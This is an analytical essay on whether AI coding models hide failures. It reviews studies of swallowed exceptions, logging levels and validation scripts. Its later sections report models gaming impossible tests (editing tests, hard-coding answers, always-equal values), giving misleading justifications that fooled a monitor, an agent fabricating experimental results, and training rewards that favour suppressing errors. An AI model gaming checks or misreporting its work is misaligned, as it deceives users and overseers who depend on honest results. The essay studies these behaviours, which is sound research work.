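The similar rates of fallbacks in AI-written and human-written code deserve no more trust than the other results, even though they go against Parris's theory. Fallbacks are hard to recognise from the code alone, and Parris says his automatic check for them relies on rules of thumb. A scanner can miss an agent's alphabetical backup for a failed clustering method, for example, because it resembles an ordinary feature. The comparison therefore doesn't refute Goedecke's complaint. It does suggest that agents' accepted code doesn't contain many more recognisable fallbacks than people's, although programmers may have deleted some before review.

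On this evidence, files from agentic pull requests probably suppress exceptions more often than human-written files do, perhaps by a third to a half. This is compatible with the study by Improta and colleagues, in which older models wrote fewer broad handlers per function than people did. Those models wrote single short functions, whereas an agent works on a whole program and can run it to see whether it crashes.

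### A vendor's report and its two readings

CodeRabbit has published figures that seem to support the claim, but it sells automated review of pull requests and so profits if AI-written code needs more review. B2B News' *CodeRabbit report links AI-generated code to higher error rates* (2025) gives the sample as 320 pull requests written with AI help and 150 that were "likely written without AI assistance". The first group had 10.83 problems per pull request, about 1.7 times the second group's 6.45. CodeRabbit identified the AI-assisted pull requests from signs such as commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes) and files that coding tools leave behind.

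Two accounts of CodeRabbit's findings on error handling contradict each other. The company's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* says that gaps in error handling and exception paths were nearly twice as common in AI-generated code as in human-written code, and that AI-generated code often omits checks for missing values, early returns and other safeguards. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit sponsored and that speaks for the company, says instead that AI-generated pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors", which would mean more defensive code.

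The company's own report is a better source than the sponsored article, and Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also describes the finding as gaps that nearly doubled. The sponsored article puts its sentence in a list of "alarming" problems, where extra checking would be out of place. It also gives the sample as 470 repositories instead of 470 pull requests. Its writer most likely misread the finding.

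If so, CodeRabbit found that AI-assisted code more often lacks checks, which differs from swallowing exceptions. In Java, code that uses a missing value without checking for it raises an exception, so the failure isn't silent. The figure would cover hidden errors only if "exception-path gaps" also includes handlers that catch a failure and do nothing useful with it, and the company's summary doesn't separate those handlers from missing checks.

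## Whether AI-written code turns errors into warnings

A handler that swallows an exception may log a warning, log an error, or log nothing. Parris found 263 AI-attributed files and 185 human ones that swallow exceptions, but his scanner doesn't sort them by what they log. Neither his figures nor a count of warnings alone can show whether models tend to turn errors into warnings.

### What can follow a warning

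Suppose the invoice job looks up its rates through a small helper function:

```python
def find_rate(currency):
    try:
        return get_rate(currency)
    except RateLookupError:
        logger.warning("No rate for %s", currency)
        raise        # or: return None, or: return 1.0
```

All three endings write the same line to the log. With `raise`, the exception reaches the caller, and the warning is only an extra note for whoever investigates. With `return None`, the caller gets an error value, which helps only if the caller checks for it. If the caller doesn't check, a Python program will still stop on the next line, because Python can't multiply 15,000 by `None`. JavaScript treats its equivalent, `null`, as zero in a multiplication, so the same mistake there would silently leave the yen invoices out of the total.

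With `return 1.0`, the caller gets a normal-looking rate, just as the function in the LessWrong example returns a normal-looking 0.

People write all three kinds of handler. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (2017), which examined C# and Java code, calls them "Log and Throw", "Log and Return Null", and, for a handler that only logs, "Dummy Handler". It counts even "Log and Throw" as an anti-pattern, although the exception still reaches the caller. The usual objection is that the same failure then appears in the log several times. The paper also suggests that programmers write dummy handlers because they don't know which exceptions to expect, so they catch them all and, not knowing what to do with them, log them. A model that writes a handler before the program has ever run often lacks the same information.

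"Turning errors into warnings" can mean logging a failure at a milder level or carrying on after it, and code can do either without the other. A handler that logs at error level and returns 1.0 follows Sajip's advice, and may even alert someone, but the caller still adds up a wrong total. A handler that logs a warning and re-raises the exception uses too mild a level but does little harm. Researchers have studied log levels much more than what the program does after a failure.

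### How agents and people log in the same projects

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It covers 4,550 pull requests by AI agents and 3,276 by humans, from 81 popular GitHub projects written mainly in Python, Java, JavaScript or TypeScript. Like Parris, the researchers used the AIDev dataset, but they compared agents with people inside each project, which largely rules out the possibility that the two groups were writing different kinds of software. The human pull requests date from the same period as the agents', so some may contain undisclosed AI help.

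The researchers searched the changed lines for calls that write to a log, such as `logger.warning`. In 380 changes they checked by hand, 96 per cent of what the search flagged was real logging, and the search found 94 per cent of the logging present. Four projects had no logging changes from either group, which left 77 projects.

Agents added, edited or removed log statements in 21 per cent of their pull requests (941), and people did so in 23 per cent of theirs (766). People changed logging more often than agents in 45 of the 77 projects and less often in 29. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019).

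The study also measured log density, the number of changed log statements per 1,000 changed lines. Across all the projects, agents' and people's densities didn't differ significantly (p = 0.274). In the 67 projects where both groups changed logging, agents' density was about 30 per cent higher, mostly because people gave them jobs that needed smaller changes. The median size was 1,279 lines for agents and about 2,770 for people, and small changes have a higher density whoever writes them. Among changes of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups' median densities were almost the same, at 1.64 and 1.59. In the 19 projects where agents made the larger changes, their density was 21 per cent lower than people's.

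Agents and people used the warning log level at a similar rate in 37 projects, agents used it more in 23, and people used it more in 17. If neither group tended to use warnings more, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 17 would still occur about four times in ten. The measure can also miss large differences. It takes the median share of warnings across a project's pull requests, which is zero whenever fewer than half of them contain a warning, so one group could write many more warnings than the other without changing the figure. The two groups' use of the error level was similar in 41 projects.

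In 45 of the 77 projects, agents and people also placed a similar share of their log statements in error-handling blocks. However, this category counts `try` and `finally` blocks as well as `except` blocks, so it includes messages such as "Starting upload" that the program writes before anything has gone wrong.

Ouatiti and colleagues didn't measure whether agents replace exceptions with warnings. They didn't analyze a message's level together with its place in the code, or record what the program did next. If one agent deletes a `raise` and logs a warning instead, and another adds a warning just above the `raise`, the study counts each as one new warning in an error-handling block. The search also leaves out `print` statements and Python's `warnings.warn` function, which are both common ways for a script to report a problem and keep running. It would also miss the warning in Parris's Python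 example, which logs "persist_failed" and returns "ok", because that code calls `log.warning` instead of `logger.warning`.

### Instructions about logging and later repairs

People rarely tell agents how to log, at least in publicly visible instructions. The researchers could see a task description or a file of standing instructions for agents for 1,308 of the agentic pull requests, and only 61 of those pull requests (4.7 per cent) came with an instruction about logging.

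The paper's headline finding is that agents failed to follow "constructive requests" 67 per cent of the time. That figure matches the instructions in task descriptions, where agents ignored 10 of 15, although two of the 15 asked agents to remove logging. Counting only requests to add or change logging, but including those in the standing files, agents followed 8 of 49, a failure rate of 84 per cent. Some agents may never have received the files, so the 67 per cent figure is safer, though it rests on 15 cases. Agents followed 3 of the 11 specific instructions and 2 of the 4 vague ones, so detailed wording didn't obviously help. Nobody outside the projects can see what programmers told their agents in private chats.

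Logging was revised again before the project accepted the code in 77.2 per cent of the agentic pull requests that changed logging and 81.6 per cent of the human ones. People made 72.5 per cent of the later changes to agents' logging, mostly without commenting on it in review, and the researchers call these people "silent janitors". But people also made 99.5 per cent of the later changes in human pull requests, and revised that logging sooner and more often, so the 72.5 per cent isn't evidence that agents log worse than people. The figure also doesn't separate repairs that turned a warning back into an exception from those that fixed a typo.

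The paper names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as typical of the models behind these pull requests, and both are old by now. (It says the data run to July 2026, which must be a slip, since the paper appeared in April.)

### Tests of how models choose a log level

Experiments in which a model adds log statements to existing code give some evidence on whether models prefer milder log levels. Ruiz Rodriguez, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs*, removed the log statements from 4,073 Python files and asked GPT-4o mini to add its own without changing the rest of the code. Where the model and the original programmer both logged in the same place, they chose the same level 59 per cent of the time.

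The researchers also scored how close the model's log level was to the programmer's, with full marks for an exact match. The average over all these pairs was 84 per cent. This score can't be used to detect a bias towards warnings, because their formula gives two thirds of full marks for logging an error as a warning, but also for logging an error as critical or an info message as debug.

The 20 mismatches they read by hand are more informative. Eight were confusions between info and debug, which have nothing to do with hiding failures. By Python's definitions, the model chose the better level in five cases and the programmer did in two. These 20 cases don't suggest a bias, but they are too few to rule one out.

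GPT-4o mini also wrote about five times as many log statements as people had. The researchers read 328 of its messages from places where the programmer had logged nothing, and 40 of them came immediately before the code raised an exception. In the example they print, the model logs at error level and the exception follows. This is the harmless "Log and Throw" pattern, but the model had been told to leave the `raise` alone, so the exception had to follow.

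Larger and newer tests have the same limitation, because in all of them a person had already decided whether the program would stop. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, had seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, restore nearly 64,000 deleted log statements in six programming languages. *Retrieval Supersedes Scale* (2026) gave the model the code and the log message and had it choose only the log level.

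### Checks that print a warning and pass

The distinction matters most in validation scripts, whose only job is to fail when something is wrong. Suppose a script compares the invoice total with the company's ledger before anyone makes a payment:

```python
if abs(total - ledger_total) > 1:
    print("WARNING: total does not match the ledger")
```

The script then ends normally with an exit code of zero, and the scheduler goes on to the payments. If the second line were `sys.exit("Total does not match the ledger")`, the script would print its message and return a non-zero code, and the scheduler could stop. The faulty version contains no exception or handler, so a search for bad handlers would find nothing. Ouatiti and colleagues' search would also miss it, because the script uses `print`.

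In some systems, labeling an error as a warning lets the code run. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) describes a checking agent for AI-written code that sorts problems into errors, warnings and informational messages. An error blocks the code, while a warning lets it run with caveats. The paper's sample report is ambiguous. It marks the code as validated and lists no issues, but gives the runtime check as `false`. The agent only runs that check when it has sample data, so `false` probably means that the check didn't run, but it could also mean that the code failed.

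*When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes individual cases in which data-processing scripts written by language models never saved their output but printed a success message and triggered the next step. Some also gave the path of a file they hadn't written. The failure became apparent when the next program tried to open the missing file.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a live agent system whose audit printed "all invariants hold" although many of its checks had crashed. The summary counted only checks with the status "fail", but crashed checks had the status "error". In the same system, 67 checks ran for months without testing anything, because their code was in a field that the program didn't read. These cases are worse than labeling an error as a warning, because the scripts reported success. They show how validation can go wrong, but not how often models write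 it this way or whether people do so less often.

### How to measure it

No published study seems to have sorted model-written handlers by what they do after a failure and compared them with human ones. The comparison would have to give the same tasks to models and to people, without asking for code that never crashes. Readers who don't know who wrote each handler could then sort it into one of five groups:

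| What the handler does | What the caller receives |
|---|---|
| Raises the exception again, or a clearer one | An exception |
| Returns an error value | A value that it has to check |
| Logs a warning and continues | A normal result, perhaps with something missing |
| Returns a default value | A normal result that is partly invented |
| Does nothing | A normal result, perhaps with something missing |

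A handler that both issues a warning and supplies a made-up value should be counted under default values, with the warning and its level noted separately. Code with no handler needs its own count.

The readers would also need to know what each task required. Suppose that in 100 tasks the caller has to learn of the failure, and in another 100 the program should carry on. A model's code hides the failure in 30 of the first set and stops needlessly in 5 of the second. A person's code hides it in 15 and stops needlessly in 20. Each makes 35 mistakes, but only the model hides failures more often than it stops needlessly. A study that used only the first set would miss the person's tendency to stop needlessly, and one that counted only total mistakes would find no difference between the two.

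Tests can settle part of this by causing a failure and checking how the code responds. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) includes suitable tasks. In one, a function must raise a particular exception, with the server's message and status code, when a web request fails. The model put the check in the right place but used names that didn't exist in the project, so the code didn't compile. A study of hidden errors should count such cases separately, since the code was meant to report the failure.

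A program can run to the end without doing what it should. In *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) paused crashed programs and had agents choose between repairing the data in memory to continue and letting the exception propagate. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, got 38 per cent of 265 crashed runs to the end, but only 29 per cent of the 265 passed the test, so about a quarter of the runs that finished failed it. These agents had been asked to keep programs running, so the result doesn't show what they would write without that instruction.

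An easier first step would be to search AIDev for changes that delete a `raise` and add a warning in the same place, then compare how often agents and people make them in the same projects. Ouatiti and colleagues have published their code, so this would mostly involve writing a second search pattern and reading some of the changes by hand. The search would miss new code that never had a `raise` to delete, but it would find the clearest cases of an error becoming a warning.

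## What models do in controlled coding tasks

In a controlled task, unlike in a repository, researchers choose the instructions and know exactly what the model wrote. Some have asked models to write ordinary functions and compared the results with human versions. Others have set tasks that a model can't complete honestly, to see whether it reports the problem or works around it.

### Ordinary functions with a human version

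*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on CoderEval, a set of 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects. For each task, the model received a description, some surrounding code and the function's name and inputs, and wrote the rest of the function. The models were two sizes of DeepSeekCoder and two of Qwen2.5-Coder. All four date from 2024 and have at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so they are very weak by today's standards.

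To judge robustness, the researchers collected the conditions that each function tests in its `if` statements and loops, such as `array == null`, which asks whether a value is missing. They then compared the model's conditions with those in the human version:

`index = (shared + extra) / human - 1`

Here `shared` is the number of conditions found in both versions, `extra` the number found only in the model's, and `human` the number in the human version. If a person tested two conditions and the model tested just one of them, the index is (1 + 0) / 2 - 1, or -0.5. A function with a negative index counts as less robust than the human version. On average, 43.1 per cent of the models' functions scored below zero, 42.9 per cent scored exactly zero and 14.1 per cent scored above zero. These figures leave out the quarter to a third of each model's functions that didn't compile, meaning Java couldn't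 turn them into a working program.

In the formula, shared and extra conditions together make up all the conditions in the model's function, so "43.1 per cent less robust" means that 43.1 per cent of the functions checked fewer conditions than the human version did. The measure counts a condition that ends a loop the same as a check for bad input. About four in ten of the functions that compiled failed their tests, and some of those probably lacked a condition because they were missing part of the required logic.

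The researchers' reading of the code is better evidence. They took the 437 functions with a negative index, this time including some that hadn't compiled, discarded those too wrong to compare, and examined the remaining 400. More than 90 per cent of the problems they found were missing conditions. The most common was a missing check for `null`, Java's marker for an absent value. In the larger DeepSeekCoder model's code, missing range checks came second. A range check confirms that a number or list position is within its limits. Missing error handling, where the code needed a `try` and `catch` block but had none, was much rarer. About 70 per cent of the problems were in the function's first line, where programmers usually check inputs.

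The models often came close to writing the missing check. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of one, and in this experiment it always chose the token it scored highest. Where a check was missing, `if` ranked second or third in 69 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues concluded that the models recognise the need for a check, and built a tool that nudges them towards writing it. But the researchers looked only at places where a check was missing. Many Java functions begin with `if`, so the word might rank nearly as high where no check is needed.

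### Why a missing check is usually not a hidden error

A missing check for `null` usually doesn't hide an error, because Java raises an exception as soon as a program uses the missing value, for example by multiplying by a missing exchange rate. Missing range checks are more dangerous. Java raises an exception if a program reads the eleventh item in a list of ten, but it will add an invoice for minus 15,000 yen to the total, and the error stays hidden unless somebody wrote a check for it.

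Code that hides errors can also score higher on the index. For example, `if (rate == null) rate = 1.0;` raises a model's score because it adds a condition, even though it replaces a missing exchange rate with an invented one. For comparison with their tool, the researchers tried a prompt that asked the models for more robust code and included the instruction to "avoid throwing exceptions if possible". A programmer who shares Karpathy's complaint would say that this instruction asks for the behavior he criticized.

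The study provides almost no evidence about how models write handlers. Only 1 to 3 per cent of the models' functions contained one, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of the human functions. Each model had at most 172 compiled functions, so this amounts to roughly two to five handlers per model. The researchers counted the handlers but did not classify them by what they did.

So these models could leave out checks and still hide errors wherever they did write a handler. For example, if a function lacks a `null` check and wraps its calculation in a broad handler that does nothing, a `null` value will cause an exception and the handler will swallow it. Without the handler, the missing check would have been obvious.

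Omission has probably become less common since 2024. The smaller Qwen model's functions tested fewer conditions than the human versions in 45.8 per cent of cases, compared with 33.9 per cent for the larger model. The length of Claude Opus 4.8's Java functions in the study by Improta and colleagues also suggests a decline. Neither result shows whether newer models add more handlers that hide errors.

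### A column that does not exist

Jamie Twiss tested models on an error that no code could fix, whereas every CoderEval task had a correct solution. According to the IEEE Spectrum article *AI coding assistants are getting worse*, he gave several versions of ChatGPT a program that refers to a column its table doesn't have, and asked them to fix the error. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add defensive checks, while newer ones were more likely to return code that ran cleanly but was wrong.

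Suppose the invoice job reads its invoices from a file and makes a payment reference from each invoice number:

```python
invoices = pd.read_csv("invoices.csv")
invoices["payment_ref"] = invoices["invoice_no"] + 500000
```

One day the file arrives without the `invoice_no` column, and Python raises an exception that names it. The fault is in the file. A model can say so, or write code that helps the user find out. But it can also change the last line:

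```python
invoices["payment_ref"] = invoices.index + 500000
```

pandas, the Python library that handles the table, automatically numbers the rows from zero, and `invoices.index` holds those numbers. The new line will run on any file. It gives the invoices the references 500000, 500001 and so on in row order, whatever their real numbers are. The references look right and no two are the same, but if someone later sorts the file differently, the invoices will get different ones. The code contains no handler and raises no exception, so a scanner like the one Parris wrote would not flag it.

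Twiss believes that the quality of the leading models levelled off during 2025 and has recently slipped, and he sometimes goes back to older versions. His test had only one task, which is too small a sample to support this. Repeating the prompt would add little, because a model that gives the same bad answer ten times has still failed only one task. A different column name might have changed the ranking.

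The result of such a test also depends on what the prompt lets the model say. If a user asks for finished code without commentary, the model can still raise a clear exception or leave a comment in the code, but it can't reply that the column is missing. Researchers should run the test both with and without this restriction.

A defensive check is a good answer if it reports the missing column by raising an exception, but not if it hides the problem by filling the column with zeros. The older models deserve credit only for checks that report the problem.

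Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes a much broader test of the same kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, part of an online summary of the card, describes two sets of 500 prompts, so many that the result can't depend on the name of one column. One set asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as running code or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled blanks.

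### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made coding tasks impossible by changing their tests. It started with 103 short but hard algorithmic problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, another benchmark.

Each task had two impossible versions. In the "one-off" version, the researchers changed one expected answer, so that a function for recognising prime numbers might have to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. The prompt told models to follow the written description, to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. If a model's code passed anyway, the researchers counted the pass as cheating.

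GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off repairs and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on 2.9 per cent (3 of 103) of the one-off algorithmic problems. On the conflicting repairs, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. This supports Twiss partially at best, because the trend differed between companies. The models also cheated more when the original task was easy, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating.

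The figure for conflicting tests is more reliable. Descriptions of real bugs are often vague, and a programmer who sees a single odd test may reasonably conclude that it shows what the project wants. That conclusion is much harder to justify when two tests require different results for the same case. Still, not every conflicting task was impossible. In one of the researchers' examples, an error message had to match the word `random_attr` in one test and `prop` in the other, and a message that mentioned both would pass. Some of the 54 per cent may therefore be reasonable solutions.

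### How the models passed

Models passed the impossible tests by editing them, writing special cases for them, recording earlier calls so that the same input got a different answer the second time, or changing what counts as equal. One of GPT-5's solutions used a value defined as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different expected answers.

These methods do very different damage. A special case puts a wrong answer into the program itself:

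```python
def is_prime(x):
    if x == 7:
        return False
```

This function will give every user the wrong answer for 7, even though it passes all the tests. Editing a test can be almost harmless by comparison. In another case, the researchers had reversed a correct test of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored it and added a comment explaining why. This broke the instruction not to touch the tests, but it left the program and the test correct.

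On the conflicting repairs, editing tests made up more than 79 per cent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods of cheating more than 14 per cent of the time. Two models with the same cheating rate could therefore leave very different numbers of errors in the code.

### When the model can report the problem

The wording of the prompt made a huge difference on the algorithmic problems. With conflicting tests and a prompt that simply asked GPT-5 to follow the description and pass all the tests, it cheated 92 per cent of the time. With the strict prompt, which told it to stop if a test was flawed, the rate was 1 per cent. For o3 it fell from over 85 per cent to 33. (The loosest prompt asked for two incompatible things, so it is debatable whether passing the tests was cheating at all. But leaving out the words "pass all tests" hardly helped.)

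Prompts mattered less in the repair tasks. GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of attempts with the strict prompt and 66 per cent with a looser one. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50 and 55 per cent.

The models may have cheated partly because stopping didn't end the task. In the main experiment, an agent had to complete a fixed number of turns, and if its code failed the tests, it received the failures and had to continue. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting `flag_for_human_intervention`. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

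GPT-5 must have been able to tell that most of these tasks were faulty, since it flagged them when it could. If it had flagged everything it found difficult, it would also have given up on many of the original, solvable tasks, but the reported loss there was small. This is the paper's most useful result for understanding why models hide failures. GPT-5 and o3 mostly cheated when the set-up called for a solution and did not provide for an honest refusal, which is probably common in everyday work with agents.

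Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models did worse on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved their normal performance, and mainly stopped those that cheated by editing the tests.

Carlini works at Anthropic, which helped fund the project, and the model with the worst headline figure came from a competitor. However, the researchers have published the benchmark and its code, so others can repeat the comparison.

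### Experiments that never ran

An agent that can't get an experiment to run is in a similar position. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had AI systems carry out machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper. They collected 201 research topics from conference workshops and chose ten for the stage in which an agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote and ran the experiments.

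In 8 of the 10 tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real run of the experiment. This is probably because the agent, according to its logs, often responded to a crash or missing software by writing code to generate plausible results and carrying on. It did this even when instructed not to fabricate anything. The canned reply in DAPLab's journal application is the same kind of silent fallback, but here the agent invented the finding of a research paper.

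Ten experts reviewed the papers, and some noticed problems. One objected that a paper gave random sampling a score of 0.65 when it should have been about 0.5. In another case, a reviewer doubted that a model could fit its data so well, and the logs showed that the agent had simulated the results after failing to run the experiment. But the experts mostly read the papers, and a language model that acted as a second reviewer and could also inspect the code found more cases.

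The 80 per cent figure is rough, because with only ten tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. It also counts cases that the automatic reviewer identified, and "synthetic" covers more than fraud, since researchers often use made-up data openly to test a method. Such data hides an error when the agent presents it as the result of an experiment that failed. The agent also ran on an old model, from around early 2025, and in *ImpossibleBench* the later Claude models cheated less than this one.

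Neither Chen and colleagues nor *ImpossibleBench* tested people on the tasks, so these experiments can show that models hide failures under pressure but not that they do so more often than humans. Programmers also edit inconvenient tests, and scientists have invented data.

### What the code reveals and what the user hears

A model that repairs a program also tells the user what it has done, and the two can differ. With the missing column, there are at least four possibilities:

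| The repaired code | The model's message | Who learns of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a clear exception | The column is missing | The user, and anyone who runs the program later |
| Raises a clear exception | The error is fixed | The user, at the next run |
| Uses the row number | The column is missing, so the references are a guess | Only the user |
| Uses the row number | The error is fixed | Nobody |

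*ImpossibleBench* measures whether the tests pass, so it scores the last two rows the same. Some of the cheating was quite open. GPT-5 wrote a comment in its code for the value that equals any text, explaining that it does this to satisfy the tests, so a reviewer who read it would recognize the cheating at once.

Other explanations were misleading. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program use a new setting instead of an outdated one, but an altered test required the outdated setting to take precedence when both were present. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating in the agents' transcripts, and it accepted this explanation. They couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had made up a justification or misunderstood the task. Overall, their automatic monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent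 of the cheating on the algorithmic problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the repairs.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that its models now cheat less, both with and without an instruction not to. According to *Section 4a*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview card, the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent without that instruction and 37.5 per cent with it. The problems differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the rates can't be compared with GPT-5's.

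An instruction not to cheat can also increase cheating. *Reward Hacking*, from the same summary, reports that on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 24 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6 per cent with one that discouraged cheating. The same change reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent. The summary also reports that Mythos Preview sometimes invented input data or reinterpreted a problem without saying so, which is close to what Twiss described.

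The most direct figures on what models tell users come from the card for a later pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of one new model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the card, reports that 4.6 per cent of the new model's summaries of code were dishonest, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate of 65 per cent seems too high for everyday use, so the test presumably concentrates on situations that tempt a model to misreport. Sonnet 4.6 is also a mid-range model, so the improvement probably looks bigger than it would against Anthropic's previous best model. Still, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside commentary on another Anthropic card, also found that honesty had improved, especially in work by agents.

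All these results come from a company testing its own models, and they cover cheating and summaries rather than exception handlers. Even when a summary is honest, only the person who asked for the code sees it. If a model leaves an exchange rate of 1.0 in the invoice job and reports it in the chat, the finance staff who read next month's total still won't know.

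## Possible causes in training data, rewards and prompts

If language models hide errors more often than people do, the habit could have several causes. Models may copy it from human code and tutorials. Training may have rewarded it, because human raters disliked programs that crashed or because automatic tests passed programs that kept going. The model may lack information about what the calling code requires. Or it may be following a user's request for robust code.

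*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, describes two broad phases in training a coding model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example requests and good answers (instruction tuning), and usually also applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, may depend on human ratings or on automatic checks such as unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one.

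| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human code | A base model already hides errors about as often as the code it learned from, and post-training changes little |
| Human ratings that punish crashes | Error hiding increases after training on human ratings |
| Reinforcement learning on tests | Error hiding increases during this training if it helps programs pass |
| Ignorance of the caller | Error hiding falls when the model can see the calling code |
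| Prompts that ask for robust code | Error hiding falls when nobody asks for robust code |

Several of these may be true at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Copying human code

Training data affects the quality of a model's code. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, trained a small DeepSeek-Coder model on 4.4 million Python functions from public projects. Semgrep, a static analyser, flagged 4.98 per cent of those functions for at least one problem. The model then wrote about 551,000 functions from descriptions, and Semgrep flagged 5.85 per cent of them. The researchers then removed the flagged functions and any with syntax errors from the training set, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. Given the same descriptions, the second model wrote code that was about as correct as the first model's, and Semgrep flagged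 2.16 per cent of its functions.

The cleaned training set was only 6 per cent smaller, so the drop almost certainly came from removing the bad examples. But not every fault was copied from such examples, since syntax errors hardly fell (from 7.13 to 6.68 per cent of functions) even though the second copy's training data in this round contained none. The experiment also provides little evidence about exceptions in particular, because 582 of Semgrep's 686 rules concern security.

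Other studies infer the same cause from similarities between human and model-written code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that code smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design, were highly correlated between human and model-written code. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) found many smells in a public training set and in 3,000 functions written by three models. Both papers conclude that the models learned the smells from their training data. That is plausible, but people and models probably also make some of the same mistakes because of the task itself. For example, anyone writing a function that reads a file might handle errors carelessly.

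If models simply imitated human code, they should hide errors at the human rate, but Parris's scanner found swallowed exceptions in a larger share of AI-attributed files than of human ones. Imitation could still explain the difference if models copy code written by different people from those in his sample. A tutorial may catch every exception and print a message to keep the example short, and a model may reproduce that handler in a program that transfers money. A model may also copy good code into the wrong setting. Karpathy's complaint that models kept turning his small program into a production system would fit this.

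Cleaning the training data could make the problem worse, depending on what counts as clean. As an example of bad model-written code, He and colleagues show a web function that saves a new user to a database and then returns "Success". They mark the missing exception handling as a robustness defect. But if the save fails, the exception stops the function before it can return "Success". If a handler caught the exception and did nothing, the function would return "Success" even though the save had failed. A developer who removed all the training examples without handlers would teach the model to write more handlers, whether or not they reported failures.

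### Human raters and the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis

Parris blames post-training in his "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". He proposes that AI systems learn to suppress visible failures because people who evaluate code penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong or degraded result. Suppose a rater compares two versions of the invoice job, one that stops with a `RateLookupError` and one that prints a total. Unless the rater works out what the total should be, the second looks better. If thousands of such ratings are used in training, the model will learn to produce code that looks as if it works. Parris extends the argument to automatic scoring, where a program may only have to run to completion in a simple test environment.

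Raters may also like to see error handling. The LWN reader who praised models in 2024 for including it would presumably have rated those answers highly. But companies can hire experienced programmers as raters and tell them to mark down swallowed exceptions. Outsiders usually can't see those instructions, so they don't know how much raters' liking for error handling affects models, or whether it still does.

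Parris's data can't establish the cause, because he compared finished files and didn't vary how models were trained. One would also expect higher rates of swallowed exceptions if models copied bad tutorials, or if users kept asking for programs that never crash. He writes at one point that the matched comparisons address the causal question, but later correctly calls the larger one observational.

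The detailed results only partly fit the hypothesis. It predicts more undisclosed fallbacks, ambiguous return values and swallowed exceptions in AI-attributed files, but only swallowed exceptions were clearly more common. Parris concludes that the pattern is real but "conditional". His scanner may be missing fallbacks, as discussed earlier. If it isn't, the hypothesis needs an explanation for why a rater would reward a swallowed exception but not an invented default, since both keep the program running.

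### How a test can reward a hidden error

Automatic tests could produce the same habit without any human rater. The numbers below are an illustration, not data from a real training run.

Suppose a model in training has to write the invoice job, and the yen lookup fails when the test runs. The test checks only that the job finishes. The model writes eight versions. Four catch the exception and use a rate of 1.0, so they finish and receive a reward of 1. The other four let the exception propagate, so they stop and receive 0.

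One common form of reinforcement learning scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. It subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

`advantage = (reward - mean) / standard deviation`

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Programs that suppress the error get an advantage of (1 - 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and those that propagate it get (0 - 0.5) / 0.5 = -1. Training then makes code that suppresses the error more likely and code that propagates it less likely. Next time, perhaps five of the eight versions will suppress the error.

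If the test instead passes only when the job raises `RateLookupError`, the same eight programs receive the opposite rewards. The advantages change sign, and training favours letting the error propagate.

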